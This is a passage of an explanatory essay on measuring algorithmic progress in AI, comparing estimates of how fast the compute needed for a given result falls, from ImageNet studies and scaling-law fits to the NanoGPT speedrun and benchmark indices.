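Raising the threshold from AlexNet's 79.1% to ResNet-50's 92.9% hardly changed the rate for images, but changing the task changed it far more. The rounded figures in the second row give about 14 months, so the published 17 is approximate too. Both translation rows end with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, so they mostly reflect the gain from one invention.

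The Dota 2 result reflects one team repeating its own project with the benefit of experience. A 25-day halving time would mean a 25,000-fold saving in compute if it continued for a year. OpenAI also gives the interval as three months rather than two, and that change alone lengthens the halving time to 39 days.

Hernandez and Brown used the image result to estimate how much effective compute had grown between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the largest training runs, from OpenAI's earlier estimate, by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and got 7.5 million. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms accounted for only 20% of that growth. They didn't conclude that hardware and spending had mattered more, because their measurement misses the gains that first make a result possible. An older game-playing system, scaled up, might have needed 1,000 times more compute to reach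 AlphaGo's level. If such gains added another factor of 100, which they consider plausible, the share from algorithms would be 38%.

### Language models since 2023

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applied the method to language models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and measured ability with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks. At every fifth point on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model.

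The median rate was 16 times a year, which means that the compute needed halved every three months. A weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, gave 57 times a year. The individual lines vary enormously:

| Index score reached | Fall in compute per year | Record-holders | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.6 × | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 |
| 25 | 210 × | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 |
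| 30 | 17 × | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000 × | 6 | February – September 2025 |
| 50 | 2.1 × | 2 | August – September 2025 |

The figure of 30,000, for a score of 45, is not credible, and leaving out that line lowers the weighted average rate from 57 to about 25. The line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the compute or less. As Scher says, the field did not improve tenfold in that week. Even without Grok 3, the line gives an implausible rate of more than 3,000 times a year.

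A reader objected that Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, were driving the overall result. Scher reran the analysis without either model and got a weighted rate of 44, while the median stayed at 16, which makes the median the safer number.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives an even more extreme case. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of about 244 million (5¹²) in a year. Scher left Grok 4 out of the main analysis because its compute was too uncertain. Including it and the other doubtful estimates raises the median from 16 to 70.

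Grok 4 and GPT-5 were released about a month apart, and much of the gap between them probably comes from how the two companies chose to spend their compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training, using a smaller model than GPT-4.5. Fitting a line through the two releases counts this difference in strategy as a month of progress.

Choosing the lowest compute figure also makes errors look like progress. Suppose ten models all used the same compute, but the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two. The lowest estimate will on average be about a third of the true value, so compute will seem to have fallen by about two-thirds. In an early version of Scher's analysis, mistaken entries for a couple of models pushed the overall rate to around 200-fold a year.

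The lines for the lowest scores start from GPT-4, which was much stronger, and used much more compute, than those scores required. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index, but it is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 because weaker models from before 2023 lack either a score or a compute estimate.

Scher's overall estimate is that the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. That interval corresponds to halving times from a year down to seven weeks. Epoch AI's own direct estimates are no more precise, ranging from 2 to 400 times a year. I think the evidence is good enough to reject a slow rate of catching up, but far too imprecise to support a particular doubling time.

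### The teacher's compute, and the test

Scher measures how quickly others can reproduce an ability once someone has it. This is easier than reaching it first, partly because of distillation. In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of a larger language model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. By the usual count, this is a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and training both took 103% as much compute as training BERT alone.

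How much of the teacher's compute to include depends on the purpose. If ten students share one teacher, each student's total could be counted as 13% of the teacher's compute, with 3% for its own training and 10% for its share of the teacher's. This reduces the saving to a factor of 7.7. Scher would leave the teacher out, because a developer trying to catch up can often use models that already exist. Leaving it out makes sense for predicting how fast an ability will spread, but would be misleading for predicting how far the best models could advance on a fixed amount of compute.

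Distilled models are hard to exclude because developers often don't disclose which models they distilled. Synthetic training data causes the same problem, since a small model may be trained on text that a large one generated.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate the gain. Developers can train models for well-known tests, and test questions may leak into training data, both of which help newer models more than older ones. The index that Scher used also gives a lot of weight to tasks such as operating software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. Some scores for older models are estimates, and the method behind them isn't explained. Starting the analysis in July 2024, when more of the scores come from actual tests, leaves the median almost unchanged, so the estimated scores are probably not the main problem, though this check doesn't rule out tuning to the tests.

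### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, avoids most of these difficulties. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a small language model to a pretraining loss of 3.28 as fast as they can. The rules fix the training text, so nobody can add text written by a larger model. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the records with their dates, times and the changes that produced them.

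The first entry, on 28 May 2024, took 45 minutes. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported the 82nd record, 81.2 seconds, on 27 May 2026. Training time had fallen 33-fold in 729 days, equivalent to halving every 144 days, or 4.7 months. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* reports that an automated research system from the company Recursive has since reached 77.5 seconds.

Progress was very uneven. In the first 233 days, contestants cut the time 15-fold, to just under three minutes, halving it about every two months. From then until May 2026, the time halved about every 14 months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a long stretch near three minutes that lasted until July 2025.

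The fast start came mostly from catching up with published research. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, inventions account for only about 14% of the gain.

The 4.7-month doubling time therefore measures how fast enthusiasts can modernise an old recipe. The improvements themselves were discovered more slowly. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach spreads roughly the same gain over the seven years since OpenAI trained GPT-2, the 2019 model that the contest's starting recipe imitates. That gives a gain of about 1.6 times a year, or a doubling every 17 or 18 months. This is even closer to the popular eighteen-month figure than the AlexNet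 result, but it leaves out improvements in training data. With a rough allowance for those, Gundlach gets 2.2 times a year, or a doubling every ten or eleven months.

### Better learning or better use of the chip

The contest measures time, which depends on three things:

training time = tokens × operations per token / operations per second

Reducing either of the first two saves training compute. Raising the third gets more out of the same chips, but the model learns no more from each operation. By January 2025, contestants needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a 13.7-fold reduction, and training time had fallen 15-fold, so nearly all the gain had come from learning more per token. One important change was Muon, a new rule for adjusting the network after each batch of text, which Jordan credits with making training about 1.5 times as efficient in its use of text.

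Other records came from better use of the chips. Contestants split Muon's extra calculations among the eight chips (15.2 minutes to 13.1), installed a newer version of the PyTorch software library (13.1 to 12.0), and stored intermediate results as 16-bit numbers (8.2 to 7.8). Together, those three changes cut the time by a factor of 1.33. But Gundlach attributes a factor of only about 1.1 to such gains over the whole contest, based on AI-assisted estimates of how many operations each record used.

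Both can be right, because some of the better learning methods slowed the chips down. Muon, for example, added extra work that a later record-setting run divided among the chips. The starting code was also already well optimised, which left less to gain. For 2019 to 2024, Gundlach's rough calculation leaves a factor of 2.25 for better use of chips, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true factor could be close to 1.

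In an account of AI progress, these gains belong under utilisation or low-precision arithmetic. Anyone who attributes the whole fall in training time to algorithmic efficiency, then multiplies it by a compute figure that already reflects higher utilisation, counts the utilisation gain twice.

Methods in the contest can also become tuned to its particular test. djdumpling tried about two dozen ideas, and several promising training rules failed because they needed more than about 1,500 steps to start working, which was roughly the length of the whole run. They might well help in longer runs. Some winning tricks may be useless elsewhere, though Muon has been used in large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

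Measured in dollars, the gain since GPT-2 is much larger than the contest's. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how the factor might break down:

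| Source of saving | Factor | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning methods | 5 | 25% |
| Better use of chips | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

Byrnes offers these numbers as a non-expert's plausibility check, and only the total is measured. Still, they show how a 600-fold saving is possible even if progress in learning methods was fairly modest.

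### The price of running a model

Prices are another way to measure progress, and they are public even when training compute is secret. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, tracks the cost of running a model to reach a given score on a benchmark. For leading models, this cost has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

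A lower price may reflect thinner profit margins or cheaper chips as well as better methods. Gundlach and colleagues therefore look separately at open models, which any company can download and sell access to, so that changes in competition distort the trend less. They then divide out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall in cost is about 3-fold a year, or a halving every 7.6 months. If hardware also became 1.4 times cheaper each year, for example, the cost of running these models would fall about 4.2-fold a year, and better methods would account for 77% of that fall on a logarithmic scale.

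Prices per token have fallen faster. Scher finds a median drop of 37-fold a year and a weighted average of 82-fold. But newer models often use more tokens because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls 40-fold while the model uses five times as many tokens, the answer is only 8 times cheaper. *The Price of Progress* avoids this problem by measuring the price of running the whole benchmark.

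The remaining factor of 3 still does not measure training efficiency. A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time someone uses it. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of training tokens. The cost of generating a token depends mainly on the number of parameters in use. Halving the parameters and doubling the training text therefore leaves training compute the same but halves the cost per token.

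The compute needed to train a model can fall while the price of running it rises. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. But it was more expensive to run because it used many more tokens at a similar price per token, so higher spending by users offset some of the apparent saving in training.

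For image recognition, training and running efficiency improved at similar rates. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to run a network at AlexNet's level halved every 15 months, and the compute needed to train one halved every 16. Language models may be different because of distillation, which Byrnes thinks is the main reason their running costs have fallen 3-fold a year. As the largest models improve, small models trained on their outputs reach scores that used to require a bigger model. If Byrnes is right, part of the fall in running costs depends on continued spending on large training runs, even after adjusting for hardware prices.

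## Splitting progress with a statistical model

The halving time for compute depends on the score researchers choose as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to label 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to label 88% correctly halved every three weeks. Better methods look less important when the target is easy, because early models could have reached it with a bit more compute. Early models might never have reached a hard target, however much compute they used, so better methods seem to explain all the progress toward it.

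Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted a single formula to models of all levels of accuracy. As *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* explains, this in effect averages over the possible targets. However, the method needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

### From a scaling law to a rate

The version for language models starts from a scaling law with separate terms for model size and data:

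L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's loss, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the lowest possible loss. The second term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. A, B, α and β are positive constants that researchers estimate by fitting the formula to real models.

To include better methods, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, treat them as if they were extra parameters and extra data:

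N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are the rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and data. Replacing N and D in the scaling law with N_eff and D_eff gives a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the year it came out. A computer then searches for the constants that bring the predictions closest to the published results.

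Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so better methods make effective compute grow at the rate n + d. It doubles every

ln 2 / (n + d) years

The constants that Ho and colleagues fitted imply that n is about 0.06 and d about 0.90. Effective compute then doubles every 8.7 months, close to their main estimate of 8.4 months.

The fit separates methods from compute by comparing models from the same year and models from different years. Suppose that among models from the same year, ten times more compute lowers the loss by 11%, and that a model from two years later has an 11% lower loss with the same compute. Two years of better methods are then worth a tenfold increase in compute, or a factor of about 3.2 per year. This rate is the effect of time divided by the effect of compute, so a fit that underestimates the value of compute will overestimate progress in methods.

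Splitting progress with a statistical model works best when each year has both small and large models, but the largest models are mostly recent. In an online discussion of the ImageNet paper, *revisiting algorithmic progress*, one participant explains that models with unusual amounts of compute for their year would help a lot. Training new ones would not easily solve the problem, because techniques designed for large models often do worse than older methods on small ones.

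### Sharing the credit

The formula can also estimate how much compute and methods each contributed to the improvement between two models. As with Davidson's invented company, the answer depends on which is counted first. Shapley values, a technique from game theory, remove this dependence by averaging over every possible order.

Suppose an old model labels 50% of photographs correctly. More compute alone would raise this to 62%, better methods alone to 66%, and both together to 90%.

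| Order | Points credited to compute | Points credited to methods |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 12 | 28 |
| Methods first | 24 | 16 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 18 | 22 |

Compute's share is 30% in one order and 60% in the other, so its Shapley share is the average, 45%. Averaging gives each change half of the 12 points that appear only when both are present. With three factors, there are six orders to average.

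Splitting the joint gain equally is a convention, though Erdil and Besiroglu note that no other rule satisfies all of certain reasonable conditions, such as treating the factors symmetrically and making their contributions add up to the total.

### Image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu built on an existing dataset of 124 image models. In their formula, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data, so a shortage of either holds accuracy down. They found that better methods halved the compute needed about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.4 to 10.

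Their Shapley shares vary with the models they compare:

| Improvement in accuracy | Better methods | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

They conclude that compute and methods were about equally important, with methods mattering more in the early years and compute more in the later ones. The two are roughly equal only because extra data is counted separately from compute. If we count it as part of scaling, scaling accounts for 58% of the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-e.

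The dataset was small for such a flexible formula. Quite different sets of constants fitted the data almost equally well, and when Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on random resamples, a different set fitted best in 2% to 5% of them. They also assumed a constant rate of progress, because they had too few early models to test whether the rate had changed.

Their estimate of nine months is much shorter than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found by retraining networks to AlexNet's level. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that AlexNet's level was an easy target, which is plausible. They also suggest that retrained old networks benefit from modern software libraries. This is less convincing, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library saves time without reducing the number of operations.

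### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them. They measured performance by loss on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the others.

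In the preferred version of the model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

In a 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho gives the estimate as 3 times a year, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 64 based on updated data. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the method, found an error in the original code, but correcting it changed the results only slightly.

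Ho and colleagues calculate that between 2014 and 2023, better methods had the same effect as about 22,000 times more compute, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share of the combined growth is 58%. The factor of 22,000 is fragile, since halving the compute needed for a given performance every 8.4 months for nine years would give only about 7,400. It is also an extrapolation, as no pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold saving. Such a pair would be unlikely, though, because early researchers didn't train models with huge amounts of compute.

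Compute's share is larger in the Shapley analysis:

| Improvement | More parameters and data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Recurrent networks, including the LSTM, are older designs that process text one token at a time. Across all the pairs that Ho and colleagues compared, scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement. These shares come from the Shapley analysis, which divides up the fall in perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty calculated from its loss, whereas the 58% is a share of the growth in effective compute.

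Ho and colleagues think the share for methods in the table probably fell because spending on compute grew so fast, not because methods were improving more slowly. They found no clear slowdown in methods after 2018, but their data could detect only large changes in the rate of improvement.

The paper also estimated the gain from replacing recurrent networks with the Transformer. The gain was equivalent to using about 7 times more compute, with an uncertainty interval of 3 to 46 times, or to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

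### Better use of data or better use of parameters

The fit doesn't reliably separate better use of data from better use of parameters. The fitted value of d is 15 times that of n, which would attribute nearly all the progress to data, but neither effect is statistically significant on its own. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data, a higher estimate for one usually came with a lower estimate for the other, and the combined effect was much more stable. Ho later reported that small changes to the fitting procedure could switch most of the gain from data to parameters.

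Even a reliable value of d would combine the gains from better training text with the gains from methods that learn more from each token, because the formula doesn't separate them.

The formula also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small models as in large ones. In experiments with very small models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured a total gain of only about 7.9 times over LSTMs from all the innovations it tested. That result would be hard to reconcile with a gain in the thousands if the saving were the same at every size.

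### One scale for many benchmarks

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor measure of how well a model writes software, and newer benchmarks often become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general ability.

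The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different exams. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. Researchers know only the scores, so they use a computer to find the values of C, D and s that best fit all of them.

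Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. If X and Y were both tested on one benchmark, and Y and Z were both tested on another, Y's results link X to Z. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on fewer than four. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at separating models near that level, but gives less information about much weaker or stronger ones.

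Only differences in ECI are meaningful, because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so researchers can compare the index with both without circular reasoning.

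A single number doesn't show which tasks a model is better or worse at. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that tests recognising places in pictures. Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks they ignore. Models looked slightly more capable on the first group, by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but the difference could easily be chance.

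### From capability to compute savings

To estimate progress in methods, the study assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute brings, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

The study estimates k by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share methods and data. Three families from Meta gave an average k of 0.168, in the study's original units, in which GPT-5 is about 0.56 above GPT-4.5. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same performance fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

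That result depends heavily on k:

| How the study estimated k | k | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| All models together, ignoring dates | 0.22 | 2.7 × |
| LLaMA 2 family | 0.20 | 4 × |
| LLaMA family | 0.18 | 5 × |
| Average of three families | 0.168 | 6 × |
| LLaMA 3.1 family | 0.12 | 20 × |
| All models, with a yearly trend | about 0.12 | 20 × |

Ignoring dates makes k too high, because newer models tend to have more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes some of the gain from methods to compute. Adding a yearly trend should help, but compute and methods improved so closely together that the fit can't separate them well. Comparing models within a family avoids both problems, though each family has only four models. The study found no reason why LLaMA 3.1 should differ so much from the other two families. Finding models that matched earlier ones with less compute,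 as in a fixed-target comparison, gave a median gain of 10 times a year.

### When better laboratories choose different amounts of compute

Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all models released at the same time have equally good methods. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that this is false, and that the resulting errors may not average out because a laboratory knows something about the quality of its own methods when it decides how much compute and data to use.

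Whitfill gives the example of two companies competing to release the best model. If Anthropic's methods are good enough to beat xAI with a modest amount of data, it has little reason to use more. xAI's much larger dataset would then appear to bring little benefit, so a statistical fit would underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much of the improvement over the years to better methods. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the fit instead attributes some of the methods' benefit to data and underestimates their progress.

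Whitfill estimated the size of the effect by simulating results with the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues. With true progress set at 45% a year, the fit gave 93% when the correlation between data and quality was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. These numbers depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

The direction of the real bias is unclear. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP is consistent with good methods reducing the need for compute, but many of the models from 2012 to 2023 came from academic papers, where the pattern may have been different.

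Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that the published rate is too high. In experiments that keep methods fixed, the data exponent β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. Using the experimental value would make the rate about nine times lower, so effective data would grow by about 10% a year instead of 2.5-fold.

Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but the factor of nine is probably too large. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula leaves out the lowest possible loss, E, so its exponent describes the whole loss and will naturally be smaller than one that describes only the part above E. They report that including E made little difference, though they say E is poorly estimated from their data. They think the gap arose because most of their models fall within a range of compute where scaling laws with different exponents look alike.

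Direct experiments also suggest that progress is faster than 10% a year. At 10% a year, six years of better methods would reduce the number of tokens a model needs by less than half. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, who all had to use the same text, reduced that number almost 14-fold from a recipe based on GPT-2, mostly with published techniques. The contest used a small model, so it can't establish the rate for large ones, but it is free of the bias that Whitfill describes.

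### Allowing laboratories to differ

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) drop the assumption of equal quality. They fit a formula to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In the formula, each model's score depends on its compute, its release period, its developer, and a remainder specific to that model.

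Between the first and last of three periods, progress shared by all developers had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. That is about 3.5 times a year, measured between the midpoints of those periods. But in the fit, the full gain had already arrived by the middle period, so an average yearly rate describes these data poorly.

Developers differed far more. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. These figures reflect everything particular to a company, including its data and any larger models it used as teachers, so they don't measure algorithms alone. Even within one developer, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

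Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They also divide the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers):

| Source of improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress in methods | +0.7 |
| Differences between developers | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual models | −1.3 |
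| Total | +2.5 |

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known training run. If GPT-4.5 used only 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute would contribute about 2.2 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the total. Compute also remained the main contributor to frontier progress when Mertens and colleagues left out all estimates from the source of the GPT-4.5 figure.

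Their method only partly answers Whitfill's objection. It allows for lasting differences between companies, but a company can still give more or less compute to a particular model because its latest methods work well. Whitfill prefers experiments that randomly vary compute or methods.

### The missing compute

Most of these estimates also have trouble with post-training, the stages after pretraining such as reinforcement learning, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. If a model's benchmark score reflects post-training but its compute figure leaves out some of the post-training compute, the missing compute shows up in the fit as better methods. For example, leaving out a third of the total compute makes the model look 1.5 times as efficient as it is.

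Ho and colleagues avoided this by studying only pretraining, so their rate leaves out improvements in post-training. Mertens and colleagues excluded models that reason at length before answering, because they had no data on how much compute those models use while reasoning. Ho's 2026 article lists an estimate from Anthropic that post-training methods improve threefold a year, but Anthropic called the estimate informal and did not explain its basis.

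### The estimates together

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 2.5 × | 1.4–10 |
| Ho and colleagues, original | 2.7 × | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, updated interval | 3 × | 1.5–64 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | about 3.5 × | not given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 × | 1–50 |
| The same, fixed-target comparison | 10 × | 2–400 |
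| The same, all models with a yearly trend | 20 × | 7–40 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, overall judgement | 20 × | 2–200 (80%) |
| Ho's own best guess in 2026 | 10 × | 2–50 (80%) |

All the central estimates are faster than doubling every eighteen months (1.59 times a year), though three of the intervals include slower rates. Their agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent estimates would be, because several rows share authors and data. Ho's article also supports a faster rate with a simpler comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a knowledge test, which implies a rate of 2 to 5 times a year.

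Most of the newer estimates are higher. Methods may have improved faster in recent years, but the newer studies also measure benchmark scores instead of loss, so their estimates include some gains from post-training and from training aimed at the tests.

The estimates are too uncertain to show whether compute or methods contributed more. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it accounts for 64% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale when methods improve 2.5-fold a year, and 35% when they improve 20-fold.

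## Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale, data and experiments

Most of the statistical estimates assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. If the proportion saved grows with scale, part of the gain depends on both better methods and more compute, and nobody could divide that part between the two, even with perfect records. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by rebuilding older methods and training models with both those and newer ones. They wanted to find the source of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated statistically.

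### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that change one part of a model and leave the rest alone. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in older versions of its components one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers that enter each layer instead of those that leave it | 1.87 × |
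| The AdamW rule for adjusting parameters instead of a simpler one | 1.67 × |
| "Rotary" encoding of word order | 1.44 × |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17 × |
| A newer schedule for the size of training steps | under 1.05 × |

Each change saved less than a factor of two, and the savings did not multiply. Together, the separate results for rescaling, word order, activation function and schedule would imply a saving of 3.55 times, but a model with older versions of all four needed only 1.33 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. Developers who multiply individual savings will therefore probably overstate the total.

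The whole step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer saved a factor of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues then included rough published estimates for improvements they could not easily test: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts (a network that uses only some of its parts for each token), 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, the four factors come to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

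### Lines with different slopes

The missing gain might appear only in larger models. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each:

loss = 1.9 + a / C^b

The exponent b was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute, C, increases. Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer:

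C(LSTM) / C(Transformer) = constant × C(Transformer)^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

The exponent on the right is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An earlier version of the paper gave these ratios as 6.3 and 26, and Epoch AI and others have quoted those earlier figures.

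Each law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes once the constant 1.9 is subtracted, and the horizontal distance between two lines is the compute saving. The lines for the LSTM and the Transformer spread apart with scale, so scaling up a Transformer increases its measured advantage over the LSTM even if its design stays the same. Early and modern Transformers had almost equal exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, so their lines are nearly parallel. This suggests that the refinements since 2017 help small and large models by similar factors.

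Another gain that grows with scale came from changing how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into model size. Under their rule, a developer with ten times more compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that both should instead grow by a factor of about 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that switching to the Chinchilla balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7 at 10²³ FLOP. This assumes that developers had followed the older rule, which is unclear for many models.

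At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the paper uses as the compute level of 2023, the reconstructed gain is:

| Change | Compute saving | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 balance | 352 × | 72% |
| Chinchilla balance | 3.7 × | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 × | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 × | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Better data, innovations that nobody tested, or errors in the reconstruction could explain the difference.

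Whether methods improved faster than hardware depends on the size of the model. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total algorithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that hardware makes in a decade if it doubles every two years. The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the method chosen for comparison. If a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year, its algorithmic efficiency grows 63% a year compared with LSTMs but stays at a factor of 2 compared with ordinary Transformers.

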